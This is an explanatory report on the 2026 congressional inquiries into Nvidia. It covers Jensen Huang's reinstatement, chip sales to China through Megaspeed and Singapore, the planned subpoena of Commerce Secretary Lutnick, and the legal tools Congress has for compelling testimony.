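Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the subpoena of Lutnick during Huang's hearing on 3 December. Tillis said he wanted to "codify" Lutnick's new commitment because Lutnick had "reneged and then re-upped". The committee approved the motion by voice vote with no audible opposition, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

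Before the vote, Scott needed either Warren's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, as Inquisitr explained. The committee has now approved one in advance, so if Lutnick stays away on 17 December, Scott can issue it that day without consulting Warren or calling the members back. This could save time, which is short because the Senate usually leaves Washington for Christmas and Democrats take over the committee in January.

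Scott's new authority covers only Lutnick and applies only if he fails to appear. If Lutnick came but refused to answer, or repeatedly said he could not recall, Scott would probably need fresh approval to compel anything more. Switching back to a closed interview would presumably count as a failure to appear, because Lotz and Pantazi say Lutnick committed to testify publicly.

Trump called the vote "insulting" on 4 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says It’s ‘Insulting’ Lutnick Was Sent Subpoena* (2026). The committee had not sent Lutnick a subpoena, despite the headline. Trump said he didn't know why senators needed a subpoena when Lutnick had promised to attend, though Lutnick had also promised to attend on 10 December.

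Boniello (2026) reported in *Trump Insists Howard Lutnick ‘Has Nothing to Hide’* that Trump said, "Let them issue the subpoena." This suggests that the White House does not plan to keep Lutnick from testifying. If it later tried to, the committee would have to find a way to enforce the subpoena, which is a separate and slower process.

### The delay in acting against Megaspeed

Senators are likely to ask first why Commerce took so long to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. BIS did so about 17 months after its agents visited the company and several weeks after news outlets reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

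The delay probably had practical effects. Nvidia's own block in 2025 applied only to Nvidia, and Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips. An Entity List entry would also have applied to server makers and resellers.

Axios reported in November that there was a growing belief within the administration that Lutnick was holding up action against Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, came close to saying so publicly. According to Lotz and Pantazi, he told CNBC that his department and others agreed on putting Megaspeed on a list of companies that pose national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen", meaning it was up to Commerce to write the listing.

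Bessent's remark is fairly good evidence that other departments were ready before Commerce was. He was in a position to know, and cabinet members seldom criticise each other on television without reason. But the remark doesn't show how long Commerce had held out, since the other departments might have agreed only in November.

Lutnick's best defence may be the criminal investigation. Commerce says it paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors might also have objected to a public blacklisting. But a listing would not have tipped Megaspeed off, because BIS agents had already interviewed its chief executive. Commerce also listed the company while the criminal investigation was, as far as is publicly known, still open. Senators could usefully ask Lutnick whether prosecutors ever objected to a listing and, if so, when they stopped objecting.

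The department's fullest public reply remains the joint statement it issued with the Justice Department a week before the listing, so Lutnick still has to explain the listing's timing.

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised the same issue on *60 Minutes* on 6 December. Talking Points Memo's *Republicans Target Lutnick, But Ask the Wrong Questions* reports that he asked why "nothing really happened" until the affair became public, and that he said something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce. "Nothing" is an exaggeration, given the records request and site visits of 2025. Cotton also said he did not want to jump to conclusions about what had happened in the department.

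Another allegation could be worse for Lutnick. According to Talking Points Memo, CBS News reported that he and Kessler had "regularly stymied" officers who wanted to examine foreign companies suspected of selling chips to China. If so, Megaspeed was one of several cases, and a request from prosecutors in that case would not explain the others.

### The classified memo

Senators also want to know what Lutnick knew about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Axios reported that a highly classified memo warning about the relationship reached him. Lotz and Pantazi write that this raises questions about how his department weighed the security risks when it cleared chip sales to companies with links to China.

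The memo's date matters. In a 12 November letter to Lutnick (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), the senior Democrats on Senate Finance and House Ways and Means cited reports that Lutnick and Trump had both received briefings on the intelligence. They added that Trump had reportedly learned of the relationship in autumn 2025, before he allowed H200 sales that December.

If Lutnick also knew by then that US officials suspected a Chinese intelligence operation against Nvidia's chief executive, he was overseeing BIS with that knowledge when it wrote the January rule Nvidia had lobbied for. If the memo reached him later, he would only have to explain the licences his department approved afterwards. The memo may also have reached his office without him reading it.

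The two Democrats also wrote that Commerce had used those licences to approve sales to Chinese companies with government and military ties, including "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. This claim is easier to check than most of the allegations against Lutnick, because the department has the applications and someone can visit the addresses.

The memo is also relevant to Jensen Huang's complaint that the government never gave him a defensive briefing. Officials apparently thought the intelligence serious enough to send to a cabinet secretary, so senators may ask why nobody warned Huang, whom it concerned. Officials may have had a good reason, such as protecting a source or an investigation. Lutnick could properly decline to discuss that in public, but he should be able to say when he received the memo and whom he told about it.

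### Jensen Huang's classified hearing

Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked Jensen Huang on 2 December to attend a classified hearing on 9 December. The hearing's subject is broader than Huang's own case, since the committee described it as foreign espionage threats to advanced US technology companies, according to *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) in Global Times, a state-controlled Chinese newspaper.

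The date of Huang's testimony then moved by a day. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Expected to Testify for Third Time* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he will appear on 10 December. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang will face another congressional panel* (2026) reported that, as of 7 December, he was still due back in Congress that week.

Crawford signed the November letters to Huang with the other House chairmen but decided not to join their interviews. A separate session makes sense for his committee because its members can discuss intelligence that the other panels could not raise in an ordinary interview. Huang apparently did not know whether he held a security clearance, and Crawford assured him that the committee would help him get one in time, according to BriefTea's *Huang asked to return for classified briefing on 9 December*, which summarises a report in The Verge.

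Of all the planned sessions, this one has the best chance of testing the suspicion that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Members could compare Jensen Huang's memory of his meetings with her against US agencies' records. Mast and Moolenaar released their transcript, but the committee can't release a classified one, so the public may learn little. If members say the evidence is strong or weak, outsiders will have to judge how far to trust them.

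### The demand for Nvidia's records

Senator Tim Scott ordered Jensen Huang and Nvidia's board to preserve records, with a deadline of 10 December. His order covers alleged diversion to China, Nvidia's internal reviews of export controls, its communications with the Justice Department, and foreign intelligence inquiries, according to Williams and Cirrone (2026), in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*.

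A preservation order is meant to stop Nvidia from deleting material that the committee might later request or subpoena, but it does not require the company to hand anything over. Scott had reason to want one because Huang habitually deletes messages, though the order cannot recover what he has already erased.

Nvidia's communications with prosecutors could be particularly useful. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its chip smuggling investigations and is treating the company as a witness, not a target, according to a Reuters report relayed by Global Times. Meeks said Huang testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about Huang's situation (ABC News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because prosecutors can subpoena documents without interviewing anyone. Still, Meeks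 took the testimony as a reason to doubt Trump's assurance that there were no national security concerns.

Democrats had already asked the government to keep its own records. On 11 November, Warren and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to the Commerce and State departments and the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked for written confirmation by 17 November that officials had been told to preserve material on chip exports to China and on the suspected intelligence operation. If Nvidia and the government both comply, investigators could compare their copies of the correspondence between them and more easily notice a missing message.

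### Sales through Singapore

The most recent formal letter extends the inquiry to Nvidia's tax arrangements and its reporting of sales in Singapore. Warren and Ron Wyden, her counterpart on the Senate Finance Committee, sent it to Jensen Huang on 2 December (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported more than $23 billion in revenue, 18% of its total, from customers with billing addresses in Singapore. It said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". In the third quarter of the following financial year, it began classifying revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately.

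Warren and Wyden wrote that this obscured the Singapore sales while US investigators were reportedly looking into Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. They also asked whether Nvidia's tax reporting treated revenue earned elsewhere, including in China, as earned in Singapore.

The timing is suspicious but is weak evidence of concealment. Nvidia said that headquarters gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. That is plausible, since investors could learn little from a billing address in Singapore about who was using the chips. Neither method would have revealed diversion. The tax question is separate, and answering it would require filings that Nvidia does not publish.

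Scott has since taken up the subject, calling in a Fox News interview on 7 December for a review of Nvidia's correspondence with Commerce and of the changes in its reporting of Southeast Asian revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). This line of inquiry now has support from both parties, which makes it more likely to survive the change of majority.

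The Democrats' letters also give different figures for the size of Megaspeed's business. In November, Warren and Coons wrote that it had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024. Three weeks later, Warren and Wyden put the total at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, which is closer to the $13.3 billion of deals in Megaspeed's own records. The lower figure may leave out purchases through server makers. The committees will need a reliable total before they can say how many chips are missing.

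### Nvidia's directors and Jeffrey Kessler

Scott and Warren signalled on 3 December that they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board, Lotz and Pantazi reported. They had announced no vote or date by 7 December. They may not need a vote, because Scott can issue a subpoena if Warren agrees.

In his Fox News interview, Scott said the inquiry should establish what the directors knew about chips reaching China and when they knew it. The directors may not have known much. Boards depend on executives for most of their information, and if Jensen Huang and Teter each thought someone else ran export compliance, it is doubtful that either briefed the board on it in detail.

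The directors should know more about Huang's reinstatement. They can say whether anyone in the administration gave them the reassurance that Vance had offered, what that person said, and whether they would have brought Huang back without it. Their answers would also help show whether officials gave the board a considered security judgement or simply passed on what Trump wanted.

Scott also urged Kessler to testify, according to EconoTimes. Kessler may know more than Lutnick about several of the disputed events. He could confirm or correct Teter's account of their dealings over Megaspeed and the H200 conditions, and say whether Lutnick knew about them at the time.

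## What changes when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so they will take over all the committees investigating Nvidia when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, who are in line to chair Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, both say the inquiry has only started. They also want to investigate the White House, including how Trump helped Jensen Huang get his job back. Republicans may be less willing to support that than the search for smuggled chips.

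By 22 November Democrats had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Their Senate majority is narrower. On election night, before every state had finished counting, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported that they had 53 of the 100 seats, including two independents.

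### What a majority brings

A committee chair picks the hearing topics, calls most of the witnesses and controls most of the staff. Warren had none of these powers when Huang turned down her invitation in June.

She will also find it easier to issue subpoenas. The Banking Committee's rule requires either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. If the rule stays in place, Democrats will have enough members to win that vote without the support of Tim Scott, the current chairman. House committees usually let the chair issue subpoenas alone, so Meeks may not need anyone else's agreement.

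### Warren's plans

According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Warren said at Huang's hearing on 3 December that the main questions were how he had put national security at risk to increase Nvidia's profits and "why our government let him do that". She described the administration officials who disagreed with her as Huang's "friends".

*The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026) reports that Warren also raised possible criminal fraud and securities law violations. A committee can't prosecute anyone, but it can send evidence to the Justice Department. Securities law is a natural subject for Senate Banking, which oversees the Securities and Exchange Commission. A securities inquiry would also let Warren ask whether Huang's denials of smuggling misled investors, even if Nvidia had broken no export rule.

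Curi notes that the chairmanship will let Warren seek subpoenas, possibly including some for Nvidia's directors. She has pressured boards before. Two successive Wells Fargo chief executives resigned after she demanded that they go, although she was in the minority and relied mostly on public criticism. Nvidia's board may be harder to pressure because it has already parted with Huang once and taken him back at the president's urging.

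Warren's aims go well beyond smuggling. She told the hearing that she would fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and she argued in an NPR interview that Nvidia's importance to the economy was a reason to break the company up. According to Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren’s Nvidia Moment Rattles Washington* (2026), Politico reported that the hearing unsettled corporate lobbyists, who saw it as a preview of how she might treat other large companies as chair.

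### Meeks's plans

"This is only the beginning," Meeks said on 2 December. He plans to hear from Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others in the new year, ABC News reported. Rubio is relevant because the State Department helps review export licence applications. Meeks also wants a full public hearing with Huang and says more hearings will follow in January, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Calls for Full Public Hearing on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

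Meeks may not need a subpoena to begin. He says he asked Huang during the closed-door interview to come back if necessary and to make Nvidia's employees and records available, and that Huang agreed (ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026)). Huang also promised to keep his messages with the president and senior officials from now on, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). These promises are useful but vague, and Nvidia's lawyers may interpret the offer of records more narrowly than Meeks does.

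Most of the questions Meeks listed after the interview were for the government. He wants to know why officials did not warn Nvidia about their security concerns, why they did not vet and reject H200 licence applications more carefully, and why they adopted no new rules against smuggling.

Meeks is also interested in the government's 25% share of H200 proceeds. By his account, Teter rejected an earlier version of the arrangement as "illegal and unconstitutional", and officials then wrote a regulation to authorise the payments. Huang responds that the payment is a regulation and "not a revenue share". The Constitution bars taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money as an import tariff. A court might accept the tariff, but Meeks can reasonably ask who designed it and whether Nvidia helped.

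Scrutiny of Nvidia will have to compete for time on Meeks's committee. He told ABC News that ending the war in Iran was at the top of his agenda and that he would begin work on cutting off the war's funding "immediately from day one".

### What carries over and what lapses

The House is legally a new body every two years, so its committees' subpoenas expire with the old Congress. A committee in the new Congress that still wants the material has to issue them again. The House Oversight Committee did this in 2021, when it reissued a subpoena for Trump's financial records to his former accountants, Mazars.

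This rule has little effect on the Nvidia inquiry. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, threatened a subpoena in November, but Huang and Teter then agreed to interviews. The transcripts remain available, and Meeks took part in both interviews. If either man lied under oath, that remains a crime after the Congress that questioned him ends.

The Senate treats itself as a continuing body because only about a third of its seats are up for election at a time, and the Supreme Court accepted this view in 1927. If Lutnick failed to appear on 17 December and Scott issued the subpoena his committee has approved, Warren would have a good case for enforcing it in January. She could also issue a new one, which might be simpler. She would have a similar case for enforcing Scott's order to Nvidia to preserve its records, and she has good reason to renew it.

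The House Select Committee on China is the panel most at risk of disappearing. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65 and renewed it two years later. Unlike the Intelligence Committee, a select committee that House rules make permanent, it will end unless the new House votes to create it again.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the China committee, will lose that position whether or not the House renews the committee. If Democrats let it lapse, the Foreign Affairs Committee could continue the inquiry under its own authority over export controls, though the inquiry might lose staff who have spent years on Chinese technology. Keeping the China committee under a Democratic chair would be an easy way to show Republicans that the inquiry is still about China.

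### How the White House helped Huang return

Democrats will probably look hardest at the eleven days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement. Nvidia's board ruled out bringing him back less than a week before it reinstated him, according to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them to Reinstate* (Tangermann, 2026).

On 20 November Trump said publicly that he would love to see Huang get a second chance. He had decided late that week to do whatever he could to help, despite his national security agencies' concerns about Alice Huang. Over the weekend he asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. This account comes from the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026).

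Huang testified that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vance offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Trump also dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, Semafor reported. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on the evening of Sunday 22 November. "I convinced them. I made the deal," Trump said the next day (ABC News, *Some Republicans condemn Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia after Trump steps in*, 2026).

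The administration has been open about this. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, said Trump was "totally involved" and called the board's decision great (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Trump argued that the country had to protect its geniuses, and Curi reports that he also feared Huang's departure could sink the stock market. A president may lawfully tell a company what he thinks of its chief executive, and Nvidia's importance gave Trump a public reason to do so.

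The claim that Huang posed no security risk is the weaker part of the defence. Nvidia's board said it was confident of this because of "input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump told CNBC that his administration had carried out "a very thorough investigation". But when reporters asked Todd Blanche, the attorney general, about the investigation the next day, he replied, "had Huang been investigated? For what?", according to ABC News' *'I don't think it was'* (2026). Huang testified that no one from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff.

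Huang's testimony suggests that any review was quick and fairly narrow. It does not prove that Trump invented the investigation, because intelligence agencies could have reviewed their own files without speaking to Huang. Trump also qualified his assurance, telling CNBC that it covered "at least" everything officials knew. Nvidia's outside review of possible foreign intelligence efforts was unfinished when the board voted.

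Blanche has since said that the Justice Department has "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia committed a crime. That helps Huang, but the board also needed to know whether he was a security risk, and someone can be open to blackmail without having broken any law.

### What Trump knew

Four senior House Democrats wrote to Trump on 24 November to ask when he first learned of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, who told him and what he did about it. They also requested all communications between the White House or senior officials and Nvidia's board from 12 to 23 November. *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) names the four as Meeks, Frank Pallone of Energy and Commerce, Jamie Raskin of Judiciary and Robert Garcia of Oversight. As ranking members they could only ask, but if they become chairs, as ranking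 members usually do when their party wins, they will be able to subpoena those communications.

Trump first denied that anyone had told him of the risk in May 2026, then later said that the concerns "could have been mentioned" but had not made much impact on him. Huang travelled to China with him on Air Force One that month, and apparently still sits on the president's council of science advisers.

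If reports of an earlier warning in autumn 2025 are right, Trump also allowed H200 sales after hearing that Chinese intelligence might have reached the man lobbying for those sales.

A separate Democratic inquiry concerns the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. According to *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given it permission to contact them, but the Commerce Department said on 20 November that he had given no prior authorisation. Teter testified that Kessler had referred him to enforcement officials. Both accounts may describe that conversation, and Teter could have taken the referral as permission.

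Meeks also objects to the White House's advice to Huang on his testimony, which included a reminder to be "thoughtful". He called this a thinly veiled attempt to limit what Huang could say. Any lawyer would tell a witness to be thoughtful, so it would be more useful to know who in the White House spoke to Huang and whether they discussed particular answers.

According to Meeks, Huang also testified that the administration had solicited Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom. That makes the gift look less spontaneous than it did when Huang described it to senators as support for a beautiful national symbol, but it doesn't show that Nvidia received anything in return.

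### Republican criticism of the reinstatement

Several Republicans objected as soon as the board announced its decision. John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had advised the board and what they had said. John Cornyn of Texas responded "Based on what?" to the assurance that there was no security risk, and asked whether the FBI had ever warned Huang about Alice Huang. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Sen. John Curtis demands answers on government’s role in Nvidia CEO reinstatement* (2026) described this as a rare break with Trump, weeks after the party's heavy election losses.

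Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, usually a Trump ally, said the reinstatement passed the security risk on to the armed forces and the public. Michael McCaul of Texas, a former chairman of House Foreign Affairs, called Trump's intervention unprecedented and, when pressed, inappropriate, but said he understood Trump's motive because the AI industry drives the economy.

Some of these critics are about to leave Congress. Cornyn lost his primary, and McCaul and Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who accused the administration of an "inexplicable desire to save Huang", are retiring. Thom Tillis, who proposed the Lutnick subpoena, is retiring too. Departing members risk little by criticising a president, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Republicans will do next year. Remarks by Curtis and Cramer are better evidence, since both hold their seats until January 2031.

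### Whether the two parties will keep cooperating

Scott said at Jensen Huang's hearing that anyone looking for bipartisanship in a broken political environment had found it. There are good reasons to think some of that bipartisanship will last. Members of both parties have wanted for years to keep advanced chips from China's military, and Warren already works with Republican China hawks on bills to tighten export controls. Many Republicans also resented Nvidia's lobbying against those controls before Alice Huang became publicly known. They can now cite Jensen Huang's admission that smuggling is taking place, which he had previously denied.

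Moolenaar has not softened his tone either. On 6 December he said Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth" and that the hearings were only "the beginning of what we know", according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026).

Trump said on 4 December that he did not want Nvidia to lose Huang but had told Republicans to question him as they saw fit, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says he told Republicans to do what they want to do* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Nvidia Inquiry to End if Congress Finds Nothing* (2026) reports that a day earlier he had posted that Congress should be "tough" but that the inquiry should end "if nothing is found". He may stop tolerating the inquiry if Congress subpoenas his own staff's messages.

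TikTok offers a mixed precedent. In 2024 Republicans helped pass a law, over Trump's objections, to force the sale or ban of the Chinese-owned app. After he returned to office he repeatedly postponed enforcing it, and most Republicans let him. They may again vote for a tough policy on China without being willing to confront Trump over how he carries it out.

The inquiry has already caused some partisan friction. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of House Intelligence, was angry that Huang had met Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026). The left-leaning site Raw Story reported in *Conservative TV host's Trump team 'cover-up' question leaves GOP chair grasping at* (2026) that Moolenaar sidestepped a question on CNBC about a possible White House cover-up and criticised Democrats instead.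 Both incidents took place while Republicans controlled the hearings. From January the hearings will be chaired by Democrats, whose questions increasingly concern a Republican president.

Nvidia's size could make members of either party hesitate. By 20 November, after Huang's resignation, the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the day he returned. These swings suggest that investors feared losing Huang more than an investigation, so the market's reaction is a stronger argument against forcing him out than against asking for Nvidia's records. Warren's talk of breaking up the company would cause more alarm and probably lose her the support of some Republicans who agree with her about China.

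The parties are therefore most likely to keep cooperating on smuggling, Nvidia's compliance and the Commerce Department's slowness, and least likely to do so on the ballroom donation and Trump's calls. Democrats can issue subpoenas without Republican help, but the White House can more easily dismiss a demand from only one party. Subpoenaing Nvidia's directors could be an early test of cooperation, because Scott is open to it but their testimony about the reinstatement would lead directly to Trump.

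## Can Congress force Nvidia and the administration to answer?

Congress has a good chance of forcing Nvidia to answer and a much poorer chance of forcing the Trump administration to. If one of Nvidia's directors ignored a Senate subpoena, the Senate could ask a judge to order compliance, which might take about a year. If a cabinet secretary refused on the president's behalf, the Senate probably could not get such an order, and any criminal charge would depend on a Justice Department that answers to the president.

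Only a subpoena creates a legal duty to appear. The Senate Banking Committee letter that Warren sent Jensen Huang in June was an invitation, so he broke no law by declining it.

### What Congress may ask about

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court upheld the power to conduct them in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The case grew out of a Senate inquiry into whether the attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute wrongdoing. His brother Mally, an Ohio banker, ignored two subpoenas, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress cannot legislate sensibly without information and that people who have it do not always volunteer it. The Senate had not named a bill it was considering, but the Court found it enough that Congress could have legislated on the subject.

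The Nvidia inquiry passes this test easily, because Congress writes the export control laws. It also resembles the Daugherty inquiry, since senators again want to know why officials were slow to enforce the law.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel answers. John Watkins, a union organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party but refused to name people he thought had left it. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt of Congress because the committee had never made clear what those names had to do with its inquiry. The Court also held that there is "no congressional power to expose for the sake of exposure".

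Under *Watkins*, Huang could refuse a question about his affair that had no connection with chips or national security, such as one about the state of his marriage. Whether Alice Huang was ever alone with his laptop is plainly relevant. Warren needs to be careful when she raises possible criminal fraud, because the Court said that Congress is not a law enforcement agency. She could still examine whether securities law needs changing, and a valid inquiry remains valid if it turns up a crime.

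A stricter test applies to a president's personal papers. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), which concerned House subpoenas for Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh whether Congress could get what it needs elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how much the subpoena would burden the president.

Meeks could face this test if he subpoenas Nvidia for its messages with Trump. Even if Nvidia agreed to comply, Trump could sue to stop it, as he did with his accountants. He would have to argue that the messages were personal papers or that executive privilege protected them, and neither argument looks strong for messages to a company about its chief executive. But even a weak case could cause a long delay. The House first subpoenaed the accountants in April 2019, and the parties settled in September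 2022. A dispute that long, starting in early 2027, would outlast both the new Congress and Trump's term.

### If one of Nvidia's directors refused

At the 3 December hearing, Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas to board members, Mollman and Feldman reported. If Warren's committee subpoenaed a director in February 2027 to ask what the board knew about Megaspeed, and the director refused through her lawyer to appear, the Senate would go through three steps.

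1. Warren considers the director's objections, rejects them in writing and orders her to appear. This is more than a courtesy. In 1955 the Supreme Court threw out contempt convictions because a House committee had never clearly told the witnesses that it was overruling their objections.
2. The committee votes on whether to report her refusal to the full Senate. Democrats could win this vote alone.
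3. The Senate votes on a contempt resolution. A simple majority can pass it, but ending debate normally takes 60 votes. If Democrats hold 53 seats, they would need at least seven Republicans, unless nobody objected.

The Senate can move through these steps quickly when both parties are angry. In September 2024 Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the hospital chain Steward Health Care, skipped a hearing despite a subpoena. The committee voted against him without dissent, and 13 days after the hearing the full Senate referred him for prosecution without objection.

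A criminal case would rest on section 192 of title 2 of the US Code, which makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully ignore a congressional subpoena or refuse to answer a relevant question. The penalty is a fine and one to twelve months in jail. Under section 194, the president of the Senate, Vice President Vance, would certify the case to the US attorney, whose "duty" is to take it to a grand jury. The statute treats certification as a duty too, but Vance's involvement would be awkward because he offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang.

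The larger drawback is that convicting a witness for refusing to testify doesn't produce the testimony. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, served four months in prison for defying the House committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but he never testified before it.

A civil suit is a better way to get answers. Section 1365 of title 28 allows the Senate to sue in the federal court in Washington after a committee files a report and the Senate passes a resolution. If the judge upheld the subpoena and the director still refused, the judge could fine or jail her until she complied.

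The best guide to timing is the Senate's case against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of Backpage, a classified ad site that the Senate was investigating over sex trafficking. A subcommittee subpoenaed documents from him in October 2015, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him. In August a judge ordered him to comply, and in September the Supreme Court refused to block the order. At that pace, Nvidia's director would run out of ways to delay around January 2028, a year before the new Congress ends.

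Few directors of listed companies would let a dispute get that far. The threat is often enough, as it was when Mast raised the possibility of a subpoena in November and Huang later agreed to an interview. In January 2026 the House Oversight Committee voted to recommend contempt charges against Bill and Hillary Clinton, who had refused to testify about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Before the full House voted, they agreed to testify.

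A subpoena is much less useful against people abroad. If Alice Huang is outside the United States and is not an American citizen, Congress has no practical way to compel her testimony. The same is true of Megaspeed's staff in Singapore, so the committees will depend on Nvidia, its American suppliers and foreign governments for information about Megaspeed.

### If a cabinet secretary refused

Lutnick has promised to appear on 17 December, so he is more likely to decline to answer a question than to fail to attend. Executive privilege lets a president withhold some confidential communications, especially advice from his aides. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) but held that it was not absolute.

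Executive privilege belongs to the president, so Lutnick cannot claim it himself, though officials often decline to answer to give the president time to decide whether to claim it. It could plausibly cover what Lutnick told Trump about selling the H200 to China. It would be much harder to apply it to what he told Jensen Huang, who was lobbying the government for Nvidia.

If the Senate held Lutnick in contempt, the referral would go to a US attorney who works for Todd Blanche, the attorney general. Since 1984 the Justice Department has said it does not have to prosecute an official who withholds information because the president has claimed privilege. Administrations of both parties have relied on that position, including in a 2019 case against Wilbur Ross, one of Lutnick's predecessors.

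| Who refused | Request | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Ferrer, Backpage | Senate, documents | Judge ordered him to comply | 10 months from subpoena to order |
| Ralph de la Torre, Steward | Senate, testimony | No public charge in the following year | 2 months from subpoena to referral |
| Steve Bannon, former adviser | House, testimony and documents | Jury convicted him | 10 months from subpoena to verdict |
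| Peter Navarro, former adviser | House, testimony and documents | Jury convicted him | 19 months from subpoena to verdict |
| Mark Meadows, former chief of staff | House, testimony and documents | Justice Department declined to prosecute | 6 months from House vote to decision |
| Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary | House, census documents | Justice Department declined to prosecute | About 3 years from subpoena to documents |
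| Merrick Garland, attorney general | House, recordings of President Biden | Justice Department declined to prosecute | 2 days from House vote to decision |

The convictions of Bannon and Navarro are weak precedents for Lutnick. Bannon had left the White House in 2017, Navarro could not show that Trump had claimed privilege over his testimony, and a Justice Department under a different president prosecuted both men. After Trump returned to office, the department stopped defending Navarro's conviction on appeal, and in February 2026 it moved to dismiss Bannon's case, though both men had already served their sentences.

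A civil suit against Lutnick would also be difficult. Section 1365 does not cover executive branch officials who refuse to comply by citing a governmental privilege with the administration's authorisation. It would cover him if his objection were personal, such as a fear of incriminating himself. The Senate could try to sue under the general law on federal jurisdiction, as the House does, but a court might decide that Congress deliberately excluded such cases when it wrote section 1365. The House's suit to make Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, testify took almost two years, from August 2019 to June 2021, and ended with a closed-door interview.

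The Senate has faster ways to put pressure on the department. From January, a Democratic majority can delay or reject nominees to senior Commerce posts and seek conditions on the department's budget. Neither step compels a particular answer, but both could create problems for Lutnick within weeks, without a prosecutor or a judge.

### Legal advice and the right to silence

As Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter could have refused to answer some questions by citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The privilege belongs to Nvidia, so its board can waive it even if Teter and Huang object.

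Congress does not consider itself bound by this privilege. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members, says each committee can decide whether to accept it. But in *Mazars* the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep the privilege. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but a judge asked by the Senate to enforce a subpoena would probably take it seriously.

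The privilege would cover only part of Teter's work. He oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance operations, according to AFP's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). A memo from him on whether a sale broke the law would normally be privileged, but a plan for persuading the Commerce Department to change a rule might not be. The privilege would not normally cover his conversations with outsiders, such as those with Kessler and with Chinese companies about the H200 conditions. Nor would it cover his conversation with Alice Huang, unless Nvidia could show that it and Megaspeed were working together on a common legal defence, which it is unlikely to want to argue.

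Nvidia may not have pressed a claim of privilege. The summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans does not mention one, and Mast and Moolenaar said they appreciated Teter's candour, according to Gooding.

The company also risks losing the privilege if it uses its lawyer's advice as a defense. Lawmakers said Huang had told them that "the buck stopped" with Teter on compliance, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). That describes who was responsible, which is not privileged. But if Nvidia argued that a sale was lawful because Teter had approved it, a court would probably let the other side see his advice.

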